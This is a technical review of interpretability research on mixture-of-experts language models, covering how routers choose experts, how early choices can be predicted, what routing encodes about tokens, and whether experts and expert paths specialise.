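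The length of the output vectors could also explain some of this influence. The outputs of layers 1 and 4 are unusually long, and a router reading 63 random directions in OLMoE's 2,048-dimensional space would still capture about 3 percent of any vector's squared length. So a long enough vector would influence every router even if their control subspaces were unrelated. Comparing the routers' responses to expert 9's output with their responses to random vectors of the same length would separate the two explanations.

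These results support a looser version of the hand-off, in which experts write much of what later routers read, but across many layers instead of mainly from one layer to the next.

### How early a choice is settled

If most of the routing signal builds up over many layers, much of it should already be present some way before the router. Fang and colleagues tested this by running the next layer's router on hidden states from three earlier points, with no training:

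| Where they read the hidden state | Similarity to the router's real input | Chosen experts predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the current layer's attention | 0.84 | 76.9% |
| At the current layer's router | 0.89 | 78.8% |
| Before the next layer's attention | 0.93 | 84.0% |

These accuracies are for generating text one token at a time. Accuracy was above 99.6 percent when the model processed a whole prompt at once, but that figure means little because the tokens of a prompt together use almost every expert (an average of 55.9 out of 60 per layer in Qwen1.5-MoE), so almost any guess would be correct.

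The current layer's experts run between the second and third points and raise prediction accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. The next layer's attention is the only component between the third point and the router, yet 16 percent of the predictions made from the third point are still wrong. Some of these errors could come from normalisation if the researchers took the vectors after it, because attention and the router use different normalisation gains.

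Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the nearest attention layer changes more routing choices than the nearest layer of experts. This is compatible with MoE outputs having more influence overall, because that influence comes from many earlier layers together. Attention acts more locally. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that in OLMoE, an attention layer usually has its strongest effect on the router in its own layer.

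Experts that the router scores highly are easier to predict than those it barely selects. Madan and colleagues usually predicted the highest-ranked experts correctly, and most of their errors involved lower-ranked ones. Fang and colleagues give an example in which the router chose experts 5, 21, 31 and 36. The predictor chose 11 instead of 31, which it ranked fifth, one place too low to be selected. Predictions were also worse in the early layers of Qwen1.5-MoE, where the router weights the experts more evenly, so the gaps between scores are smaller.

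Accuracy can be much lower in larger models. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) tested predicting experts one layer ahead in a system for running trillion-parameter models. The predictions included 64.7 percent of the chosen experts on average, but this ranged from 1 to 84 percent across individual layers. Predicting that each token would use the same experts as the previous token identified 32 to 36 percent.

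Prediction accuracy also falls quickly with distance. *SeqMoE* (2026) reports that methods based on hidden-state similarity can predict only one to three layers ahead. So although a few experts influence routers ten layers later, the full set of experts for a layer is usually determined only shortly before that layer runs.

Training can also adapt a model to routing decisions made in advance. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a predictor that starts as a copy of the next layer's router and learns corrections to it. It receives the hidden state and lists of the experts that ran at the current layer and for the previous token. In most layers of the larger of the paper's two models, the prediction replaces the router's choice, and training compensates for the difference.

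### What older choices add

Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, asked whether earlier choices of experts help predict the next one when the latest choice is already known. They recorded each layer's choice as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every expert that ran. They trained linear probes to predict the router's scores in OLMoE's twelfth layer, first from the eleventh layer's choice alone and then with choices from earlier layers added.

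| Layers of past choices | R² in OLMoE, layer 12 | R² in JetMoE, layer 12 | R² in JetMoE, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.209 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.623 | 0.350 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.352 | 0.344 |
| 8 | 0.663 | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| 11 | 0.665 | – | – |

In OLMoE, the older choices raise R² from 0.599 to 0.665, and nearly all of that gain comes from the eight most recent layers. In JetMoE, which runs 2 of 8 experts, the gain from using four layers instead of one is larger, at 0.143 for layer 12 and 0.205 for layer 20. The researchers committed to this comparison before running it, and the 95 percent intervals for both gains were well above zero.

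The difference between the models makes sense because a single routing choice can carry less information in JetMoE than in OLMoE. JetMoE chooses 2 of 8 experts, which allows only 28 combinations, or less than 5 bits, compared with 32 bits for OLMoE's 8 of 64. JetMoE's latest choice therefore leaves out more of what the next router responds to, and older choices can supply some of it.

Li, Tahara and Sei trained small neural networks on the JetMoE data to test whether the latest choice contains the same information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Given only the latest choice, the networks improved R² by at most 0.01 over the linear probes. Adding the three previous choices raised R² by 0.171 and 0.219. A network with about the same number of parameters but no older choices didn't close the gap. The latest choice has only 28 possible values, so one would expect a more complex predictor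 to find little that a linear probe misses.

The experiments are small. Each 129-token block of Wikipedia text supplied a single token, and each probe in the table was trained on 512 examples and tested on 256. More importantly, the "latest choice" records only which experts ran, not their scores or the rest of the hidden state, either of which might make the older choices unnecessary.

### Prediction and cause

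A router's choice can predict the next router's choice without causing it. Suppose both routers read a direction that the embedding sets, and each sends punctuation tokens to expert 5 in its own layer. The first choice then predicts the second perfectly for punctuation. But forcing the first layer to run expert 8 instead would not change the second router's choice, unless the first layer's experts 5 and 8 write different values along a direction that the second router reads.

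The prefetching results suggest that such common causes are important, because much of the next layer's choice of experts can be predicted before the current layer's experts have run.

A comparison by Li, Tahara and Sei shows particularly clearly that a good predictor of router scores need not be something the router reads. They predicted the scores in OLMoE's twelfth layer from either the list of experts that had run in earlier layers or the vectors those experts had written. The list gave an R² of 0.67, and the vectors gave only 0.07. But the router reads the hidden state, not the list, so an earlier choice of experts can affect it only through what those experts wrote there or through later components that responded to what they wrote.

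Compression explains at least part of this odd result. The researchers reduced each record to 32 numbers, which kept 52 percent of the variation in the lists of experts but only 15 percent in the records that combined the experts' identities with their outputs. The list also compactly summarizes what earlier routers read, so it can contain information about properties of the token that the later router reads directly.

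Li, Tahara and Sei say their results don't establish causal memory. When they used past expert choices to control routing in OLMoE, next-token prediction did not reliably improve. Removing expert 9's output in OLMoE gives stronger causal evidence, but it removes a whole vector, a bigger change than a router makes when it picks a different expert. A direct test would swap one chosen expert for another at a single layer, leave the rest of the model alone, and count how many later choices change.

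## What does the routing signal encode about a token?

A router could sort tokens by surface form (their vocabulary entry, language, or position in the text) or by what they mean or do in context. Ye and colleagues argue that routing mostly ignores surface form, but an influential earlier paper concluded almost the opposite.

A control subspace with dozens of dimensions can encode both kinds of information. *RouterInterp* (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to predict which experts would run, and the predictions generally got worse when fewer features per token were available. Routing therefore seems to depend on many features at once, and the dispute is about how much each kind of information affects routing at each depth.

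### Does the same token always go to the same expert?

*OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early family of open MoE models, found that tokens with the same ID always went to the same expert, whatever the context. These assignments formed very early in training and stayed almost exactly the same, even after the developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52 to 20 percent and changed the training objective. Their explanation was that an expert already trained on a token handles it better than one that isn't, so sending the token elsewhere raises the loss and training reverses the change.

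Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b can route the same text to different experts depending on context. They put the word "apple" in an everyday context and a coding context, and a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one. In the first layer, the model used many of the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Two examples are enough to refute the claim that a token always goes to the same experts, though they can't show how much context usually matters.

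Wang and colleagues believe OpenMoE's models had trained too little, but they didn't test this. The explanation also fits poorly with OpenMoE's checkpoints, since more training may not help if the assignments stop changing early.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, instead point to how OpenMoE's routing was analyzed. OpenMoE's developers pooled each token's routing over a whole dataset and reported results for only one layer. Pooling can hide the effect of context. If a token goes to expert 3 in everyday text and expert 8 in code, the pooled counts show a stable preference for expert 3 as long as everyday text is more common.

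Hayashi and colleagues therefore compared individual positions, layer by layer. From a single prompt, they had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 versions of a sorting function in C. The model picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer. They lined up the versions and measured overlap as the number of experts that two positions share, divided by the number that either one uses. Sharing six of eight gives 6/10, or 0.6, and random choices would give about 0.016. These are the results for programs that differ in more than comments and spacing:

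| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 26 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 34 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 38 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

This table partly supports both sides of the dispute. Two occurrences of the same token share between six and seven experts in the first layer but only four or five near the end, so context affects routing. But in every layer listed, they overlap at least twice as much as different tokens do, so the token's identity also affects it.

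The same-token figures would probably be lower in ordinary text, because all the programs came from one prompt and did the same job. In 20 pairs of programs that began identically and then diverged, the overlap for matching tokens fell from 0.58 just after the divergence to 0.29 two hundred tokens later.

Hayashi and colleagues attribute the rise for different tokens in the middle layers to context, which makes the tokens' hidden states more alike. Popular experts could also produce some of this rise. One expert in layer 14 ran for 67 percent of tokens, so two unrelated tokens would both use it about 45 percent of the time. The random baseline puts that chance at 0.1 percent because it assumes that all 256 experts are equally popular. A baseline built from how often each expert runs would be fairer.

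### Probing the two parts of the hidden state

Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict three surface features separately from the router-visible and router-blind parts of the hidden state: the language, the position in the sequence and the token's ID, limited to the top 100 IDs. They scored the results by normalised mutual information, which is 0 percent if the hidden state contains no information about the feature and 100 percent if it fully determines the feature.

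The router-blind part scored higher for all three features, in all six models and at every layer. The gap was narrower in the first and last layers and widest in the middle layers, where Ye and colleagues describe surface features as "nearly absent" from the routing signal.

However, the router-visible part has only about 1 to 6 percent of the dimensions, and any subspace that small would probably score lower. To see how much lower, suppose that English and French tokens are equally common, and that their hidden states have the same spread in every direction and differ only in their averages. Measure the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A random subspace with r of the D dimensions keeps about r/D of the squared distance, so

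distance in the subspace ≈ √(r/D) × distance in the full hidden state.

With OLMoE's 64 of 2,048 dimensions, a distance of 6 shrinks to about 1.1. If the router read a random subspace of this size, the best possible probe would get these scores:

| Distance in the full hidden state | Score from the router-blind part | Score from the router-visible part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 40% |
| 6 | 98% | 12% |

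A router whose directions had nothing to do with language would therefore still produce a large gap, and could also produce the dip in the middle layers. If the distance between languages fell from 12 to 6 in those layers, the router-blind score would barely change, but the router-visible score would fall by more than two-thirds.

Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so we can't use this calculation to determine how large the real gap should be. Running the same probes on random subspaces with as many dimensions as the control subspace would settle the question, but Ye and colleagues don't report this test. In their random baseline, they used random coordinates to predict experts rather than surface features.

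The closest published comparison, *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ways to detect whether OLMoE had seen a text during fine-tuning. The router's projection of the hidden state worked better than a random projection of the same rank, scoring 0.66 against 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a router's projection can preserve more information about a property than its rank would predict. It is unknown whether it preserves more or less than expected about language, position or token identity.

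A large enough set of expert choices reveals a lot about token identity. Hayashi and colleagues report that *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* reconstructed 91.2 percent of input tokens from the record of which experts ran. This result is compatible with Ye and colleagues' account of the middle layers, because the first and last layers could supply most of that information.

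A result from *Self-Routing* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it. The paper's models have no router matrix and route tokens directly from designated hidden-state coordinates. The researchers ran about 4.5 million tokens of web text through a model and listed the 20 tokens that each expert received most often. The lists were noisy in early layers, but stable groups, including punctuation, function words and numbers, appeared from the middle layers onward.

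This is the opposite of what we would expect if surface features faded from the routing signal in the middle. But the design is unusual, and a list of 20 common tokens leaves out the thousands of rarer ones an expert may receive. The groups could also reflect what the tokens do in a sentence, since "function word" is as much a grammatical role as a surface feature.

### Changing the meaning but not the word

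*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled tests of whether meaning affects routing. The first used 1,000 sentence pairs from the WiC benchmark. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in different senses, such as "carry" in a person carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water. If only the token's identity mattered, the experts chosen for the word would overlap equally in same-sense and different-sense pairs.

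The second test, which used a benchmark called SWORDS, replaced the word but kept the rest of the sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserves the meaning, while "notable" changes it. In both tests, the prompt consisted of a request to define the word in its context and the start of an answer that repeated the word, so the words just before the repeated word were always the same.

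The six models choose between 1 and 8 routed experts from as few as 8 or as many as 256, so the researchers corrected the overlap for chance. Two random choices of k experts out of N share k²/N experts on average, which gives

score = (experts shared − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The score is 0 when two uses of a word share only as many experts as expected by chance, and 1 when they share all of them. DeepSeek-R1 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so two uses would share 0.25 experts on average by chance. If they share five, the score is 0.61.

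All six models had more overlap when the sense stayed the same (p < 0.001) and when the replacement preserved the meaning (p < 0.0001). In the word-sense test, the difference was usually largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Mixtral-8x7B showed the effect with only 8 experts per layer, so having few experts doesn't by itself make routing insensitive to meaning and can't alone explain OpenMoE's result.

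The differences are small, though, averaging a few hundredths on this scale across layers. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would be about half an expert out of eight. A word used in different senses is still routed to many of the same experts, so the word and the prompt seem to largely determine the choice of experts, and the sense adjusts it.

Neither test completely isolates meaning. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, and routing could depend on topic instead. Words with similar meanings also tend to have similar embeddings, so a router that used only embeddings might treat "splendid" more like "glorious" than like "notable". The prompt may also exaggerate the effect, because a word's sense is especially relevant when the model is about to write a definition.

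Olson and colleagues also suggest that semantic routing grows stronger with model size. Their six models come from three families that differ in number of experts and in training, and Llama-4-Scout doesn't fit the trend, so the link to size remains a guess.

Context can also affect routing over much longer stretches of text. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) recorded which experts ran just before a Qwen model ended its answers to ten maths problems. The model was about to produce the same end marker every time, but the expert choices grouped by problem, with less than 5 percent mixing. However, the experts were processing the token *before* the marker, and that token may differ between problems, which weakens the evidence.

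### Changing the language but not the meaning

Translation is the opposite test, because it preserves the meaning but changes nearly all the tokens. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares routing in English with routing in 12 other languages, using parallel passages from the FLORES-200 translation dataset. The models studied are Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE.

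Words in different languages don't line up one to one, so the researchers averaged the router's weights over all the tokens in a passage to get each expert's share. They then measured how far the shares for the translation diverged from those for the English version, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). They also adjusted for routers' tendency to concentrate weight on fewer experts in deeper layers.

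Routing differs between languages in the first and last layers and is much more similar in between, so the divergence forms a U when plotted by layer. The pattern is clearest in Qwen3. Phi-3.5-MoE shows it only when its first two layers are excluded, because its first layer sends every language to the same few experts, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. In OLMoE, an English-only model, the U appears for French and Chinese, which the model can partly process, but not for most other languages.

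Routing is also related to how well a model understands a language. Languages with lower divergence in the middle layers had higher scores on a reading test based on the same passages. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss. Bambara, on which the models scored close to chance, had high divergence in all layers. This suggests that the middle layers route by something like meaning, but only when the model can extract it.

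Bandarkar and colleagues also compared English mathematical and medical texts with general English text, and found that routing differed most in the middle layers. This makes it less likely that middle-layer routers simply treat all text alike. The pattern was weaker than the one for languages and in the opposite direction, which is what we would expect if these layers respond more to subject matter than to language.

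This is better evidence than the probes that language affects routing less in the middle layers, because it compares actual routing across layers whose routers all have the same number of experts. It doesn't show that the routers filter out language, though, because hidden states in different languages may grow more alike in the middle layers, as earlier research found in dense models. Ye and colleagues found that the router-blind part encodes language consistently at all depths, but a probe with that many dimensions could miss a large drop in the signal's strength, as the calculation above shows.

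Averaging over a passage also hides which expert each word goes to. Suppose a model sends English nouns to expert A and verbs to expert B, and does the reverse in French. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the averages are identical and the divergence is 0, although every word went to a different expert from its translation. So low divergence doesn't prove that a word and its translation use the same experts, though a case this extreme is unlikely. Even the averages still depend somewhat on language. Bengali and Assamese, which are closely related, had much more similar routing in the middle layers than Bengali and French did.

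### Early, middle and late layers

The best-supported claim is that early routers respond mainly to the token itself. Comparisons of individual tokens in Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b support this, as does the earlier finding that embeddings directly influence OLMoE's first routers but that this influence then fades. Context affects even the first router, because attention runs before it and brings in information from other tokens. This is probably why matching tokens in Qwen3.5 overlap by 0.71 rather than 1 in the first layer.

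In the middle layers, context, word sense and subject matter influence routing more, and language influences it less. Several groups found this with different models and methods, so the direction of the change is fairly well supported. The stronger claim that surface features are nearly absent from the routing signal is less well supported, because it depends on probes without a size-matched control. The overlap between matching tokens in Qwen3.5 is evidence against it, at least for token identity, but it comes from one model and one programming task.

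Routing in the late layers is the least understood. It diverges between languages again, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that the last layers send most of the tokens in a non-English passage to the same few experts. This may be because these layers route by what the model is about to write. Wang and colleagues suggest this to explain an odd result in gpt-oss-20b. While reading its input, the model sent a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon to almost the same experts in the deeper layers. The routing differed only once the model began to answer the question.

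Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because gpt-oss begins its answers with the same few tokens, whatever the prompt. The similarity decreased when they removed the template that marks the text as a conversation, and a model without reasoning training didn't show a comparable effect. Both observations fit the hypothesis, but neither separates the effect of the current token from that of the next one. To separate them, one could compare late-layer routing across positions with the same current token but different next tokens, and then across positions with different current tokens but the same next token.

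## Does a narrow routing signal make experts specialise?

Ye and colleagues argue that the way routers choose determines what experts end up doing. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each routing decision is coarse, so it sends many kinds of token to the same expert.
2. Each layer's router sorts tokens along a different axis.
3. Fine distinctions therefore appear only in the expert path. Single experts are polysemantic, and paths are monosemantic.

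Suppose the first layer sends food words to expert A and tool words to expert B, and the second layer sends singular words to expert C and plural words to expert D. Expert A handles both "apple" and "apples", but only singular food words take the path from A to C.

Expert A isn't polysemantic in this example, though, because it covers one broad topic. Coarse routing makes each expert handle many fine categories, but those categories could be closely related, so the premises alone don't establish that experts mix unrelated concepts. The first premise is also doubtful, because Ye and colleagues define a path by the top expert in each layer, and the full choice of experts can carry far more information.

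### Tokens that share a path

To illustrate the idea, Ye and colleagues plotted the top expert for 500 colons at all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Language models wrote the texts, which used the colon in three ways: before a type in code ("a: int"), before a list or explanation, and between hours and minutes. The three uses formed visibly different bundles of paths. The plots arrange the experts to reduce crossing lines, but the arrangement is the same for all three uses, so it can't have created the differences.

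The colon example shows that routing depends on context, but not that the model needs a whole path to tell the uses apart. Separating three uses takes less than 2 bits, and the choice of top expert in a single Qwen3 layer can carry 7. The text around the colons also differs a great deal, so the router could be responding to a digit before the colon, or to the fact that the text is code, rather than to the colon's function. Comparing colons within Python would be a harder test, since Python uses them in type annotations, dictionary entries and slices.

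Ternovtsii and Bilak made a similar comparison in a small model that picks experts in several rounds, using the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Of all the experts that ran for either use, only 14 percent ran for both in the first two rounds, and 33 percent in the third. The experts differed a lot for the same token, but this result comes from a single pair of phrases.

The main evidence for paths comes from about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text. Ye and colleagues recorded each token's top expert in layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose top experts matched in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They report thousands of similarly coherent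 groups.

Nine choices among 32 experts allow 32⁹ paths, or about 35 trillion, which corresponds to 45 bits. If every path were equally likely and tokens took them at random, the expected number of matching pairs would be

(10 million)² / 2 ÷ 35 trillion ≈ 1.4.

Thousands of groups therefore can't be a coincidence, but tokens with similar hidden states would tend to match at all nine layers whether or not the routing signal is narrow. The number of possible paths doesn't explain the grouping either, because 24 bits would be enough to give each of the 10 million tokens its own path.

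The length of the path also affects how coherent the groups look. With one layer there are at most 32 groups, so each is large and mixed, while with many layers most tokens are alone in their group. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model with 24 MoE layers and 16 experts per layer, then recorded the paths of 7.18 million tokens. There were 6.26 million distinct paths, so at least 74 percent of the tokens took a path that no other token took.

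Gu and colleagues found that some of the common paths mostly handled punctuation, while others handled people's names, verbs such as "said", or expressions of time. This independently supports the claim that paths group tokens by linguistic function. They also describe tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths, but this is less informative because 7 million tokens can occupy only a tiny fraction of about 10²⁹ paths.

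The result from Ye and colleagues doesn't show that the grouping requires several layers. Any method that sorts tokens by their hidden states will produce small groups of similar tokens if it divides them finely enough. They tested only one path length and don't report how many tokens shared a path with another token. A fairer test would divide a single layer's control subspace into as many groups as there are paths, then check whether those groups are less coherent than the groups formed by paths.

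### The diversity of the clusters

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the semantic groups come from the control subspace. At each layer from 8 to 16, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then grouped the tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers. They did this separately for the router-visible part, the router-blind part and the whole hidden state, and sampled 100 groups from each. After removing the roughly 5 percent that an automated rater found uninterpretable, they counted the different tokens in samples of ten from each group:

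| Part of the hidden state | Different tokens per ten |
|---|---|
| Router-visible | 4.3 |
| Router-blind | 1.1 |
| Whole | 1.4 |

Groups from the router-blind part were almost entirely repetitions of one token, while groups from the router-visible part contained different tokens with a similar function. This is the most direct evidence that the two parts organise tokens differently. However, these groups came from k-means, not from the router's choices. Some of the different tokens may also be trivial variants of the same word, since a vocabulary can have separate entries for "cat", "Cat" and "cat" with a space before it.

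The two parts also differ greatly in size, with 32 and 2,848 dimensions, and compression alone can mix tokens. Projecting onto a random subspace of r dimensions shrinks all squared distances by the same factor on average, but each one varies around that average by about √(2/r), which is 25 percent for 32 dimensions. Suppose one occurrence of "cholesterol" is slightly closer to another "cholesterol" than to "sugar". A random projection could easily reverse that order, but it would rarely bring "Tuesday" closer than either. Random subspaces could therefore also produce groups that are both diverse and coherent.

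Repeating the test with random 32-dimensional subspaces would show how much of the 4.3 comes from size alone. Comparing one random subspace shared by all layers with a different one at each layer would test whether changing directions between layers matters. Ye and colleagues report neither control.

### Training models with different routers

To test whether narrow routing *forces* experts to specialise in combination, one could train models that differ only in how much information their routers can use, then measure what the experts do. The closest existing experiments change the router but measure model quality instead.

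Gu and colleagues limited the number of paths. They trained a model for 5,000 steps, found its most common paths, and continued training with only those paths allowed. They define a path by the top expert in each layer, so the middle column counts only the information in those choices:

| Paths allowed | Maximum information | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 46.2 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 48.2 |
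| 500 | 9.0 bits | 48.9 |
| Any | 96 bits | 48.7 |

With 500 paths, the choice of top experts across all 24 layers can sort tokens into at most 500 groups, yet the model did as well as with unrestricted routing. Even if paths can separate tokens very finely, that didn't seem necessary for this model's performance on the benchmarks. The model had only 0.9 billion parameters, so a larger one might benefit more from finer distinctions.

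The second premise, that each layer sorts along a different axis, faces a related problem. In Gu and colleagues' best design, every four consecutive layers share one router and so read the same directions. After the experts of neighbouring layers were matched up, a token's top expert stayed the same from one layer to the next 86 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for separate routers. Paths became more concentrated, and the groups of tokens that followed them looked more coherent. Perplexity improved from 12.9 to 12.3.

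So paths can group similar tokens without a new set of directions at every layer. Labzin and colleagues found that sharing routers badly damages models trained with separate ones, but here the experts trained with the shared routers from the start. The comparison between the smaller models doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the researchers removed the load-balancing loss only from the versions with shared routers. They also trained 16-billion-parameter models without the loss in either version, and sharing still improved results on 10 of 12 tasks.

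A path also carries less information if the matching expert comes next 62 percent of the time. With 16 experts, each choice could otherwise add 4 bits, but at this rate it adds at most about 2.4 once the previous choice is known. The 45 bits for gpt-oss-20b are likewise an upper limit, and the real figure depends on how often neighbouring layers make matching choices.

Yang and colleagues argue that routing in a high-dimensional space limits specialisation, because hidden states and expert vectors are nearly perpendicular and different experts' scores are too close together. They therefore expect narrower routers to make experts more distinct. As evidence, they report that their two-dimensional router produced much more varied angles between vectors, with a variance in cosine similarity close to 0.5. But random directions in r dimensions have a variance of 1/r, so any evenly spread set of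 directions in a plane would give 0.5, and the result doesn't show that the experts learned different things.

### How related are one expert's tasks?

If each expert has to handle many fine categories, those categories might belong to a single domain or be unrelated. *RouterInterp* argues that they are unrelated, which it calls the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Combining them may be efficient because categories that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Load balancing could also cause experts to mix unrelated categories. If a training batch covers only a few topics but has to use all the experts evenly, each topic's tokens must go to many experts.

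To test the hypothesis, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would lower the expert's score relative to the score needed for selection, and kept the 20 features that most specifically supported choosing that expert. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

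If the clusters were equally large, 20 random features would fall into an average of

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters, or fewer if some clusters were larger than others. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones but still cover many subjects. One expert responded to both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices. The paper treats a single cluster as the prediction of domain specialisation, which is too strict. An expert in medicine would also occupy several clusters if anatomy and diseases had separate ones.

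The researchers then had a language model explain each expert using its 45 most influential features. Another model used the explanation to predict whether the expert would run on new text. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if most positive predictions are correct and most real uses of the expert are found. The explanations averaged 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, much higher than the 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most common tokens. However, about half of the positive predictions for gpt-oss-20b were wrong.

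*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) instead concludes that experts specialise in narrow tasks. It reports an OLMoE expert that closes brackets in LaTeX and a Qwen3 expert for Iranian administrative geography. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert from 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was especially large. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

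Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring. Herbst and colleagues tested each label on ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts were active. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67. *RouterInterp* used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, so the same strategy would score only 0.26. It also didn't restrict the positive passages to those where the expert was most active. In *RouterInterp*'s harder test, Herbst and colleagues' method of writing labels scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. An expert can therefore have one clear role in the passages where its output is largest and many other roles elsewhere.

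Herbst and colleagues also tested labels for 30 OLMoE experts on new prompts. On prompts written to match its label, an expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, it didn't run in 80 percent of cases. The result for matching prompts supports the labels, but the other result doesn't add much, because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token and an average expert is therefore inactive for 87.5 percent of tokens.

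Other evidence for coherent experts comes from what they write to the residual stream. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of the experts at three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This output is a weighted sum of the individual experts' outputs, and the autoencoder computes each feature's strength linearly before discarding weak features. An active feature's strength is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution from each expert and a constant.

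These contributions were much more concentrated than the router's weights. At layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied an average of 51 percent of the positive contributions, while the largest router weight averaged only 23 percent. Zhuo and colleagues then examined the features to which each expert contributed most. For one expert, 87 percent of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 2 percent of features sampled from the other experts. For another, 78 percent concerned geometry. These examples were chosen for their clear themes, and a different expert's features covered both algorithms and exercise and health.

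Zhuo and colleagues' results appear to conflict with superposed specialisation, since both concern whole experts and use autoencoder features. But *RouterInterp* examines the features that lead a router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues examine the features that the expert produces. A router might choose an expert for tokens about spices even though the expert contributes very little to the output for them. Qwen3 also has 128 experts per layer, four times as many as gpt-oss-20b, so each one may have fewer subjects to cover. Applying both methods to the same layer, and counting clusters the same way, would show whether the conflict is real.

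### Clearer neurons inside mixed experts

Herbst and colleagues report a different kind of specialisation in individual neurons. They compared MoE and dense models using probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, and limited how many neurons each probe could use. With just one neuron, the best probes were often nearly perfect in MoE models and noticeably worse in dense models. OLMoE outperformed a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The MoE advantage was largest in models that run the smallest share of their experts.

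However, the comparison gives MoE models more chances to score well. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer in a dense model but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. From 5,000 examples of a concept, an average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310, leaving fewer than 80 for the test. Unless they chose the best experts using separate data, the best of thousands of scores from such small tests will partly reflect luck. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts and fewer tokens per expert, so luck could also produce some of the trend with sparsity.

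A simpler model avoids this problem. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They compared a dense network with versions that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, fewer features shared each dimension. Two features can interfere only if they use the same expert, so sending them to different experts reduces superposition.

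The share of experts that ran stayed between 20 and 25 percent, so this comparison shows the effect of dividing a network into more experts rather than of running a smaller share of them. The MoE networks reconstructed the features less accurately than the dense one, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Reducing superposition didn't make every expert specialise. In a separate test, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each, starting from ordinary random weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 didn't represent any feature cleanly. When each router initially assigned its experts different features, this number fell to 335. When all features were equally important, the experts stored all of them in superposition. How experts specialise therefore depends on the starting weights and the data as well as the architecture. The artificial features in these tests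 are independent and far simpler than language, so the figures may not carry over to real models.

A model can have monosemantic neurons and paths but polysemantic experts. Suppose expert 5 has one neuron for spices and another for preprocessor commands. Each neuron is monosemantic, but the expert is polysemantic. If the next layer sends spices to expert 3 and preprocessor commands to expert 7, the path from 5 to 3 is monosemantic. Herbst and colleagues' claim that whole experts are narrow specialists therefore contradicts Ye and colleagues, but their findings about neurons don't.

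### Does the router or the hidden state do the sorting?

Wang and colleagues propose that experts specialise to the extent that hidden states already fall into groups, because similar hidden states get similar scores. This explanation doesn't depend on narrow routing. They compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical texts and found that texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. They also repeated inputs up to 12 times, which strengthened a direction common to the hidden states. Texts then used more similar experts, even when they came from different domains.

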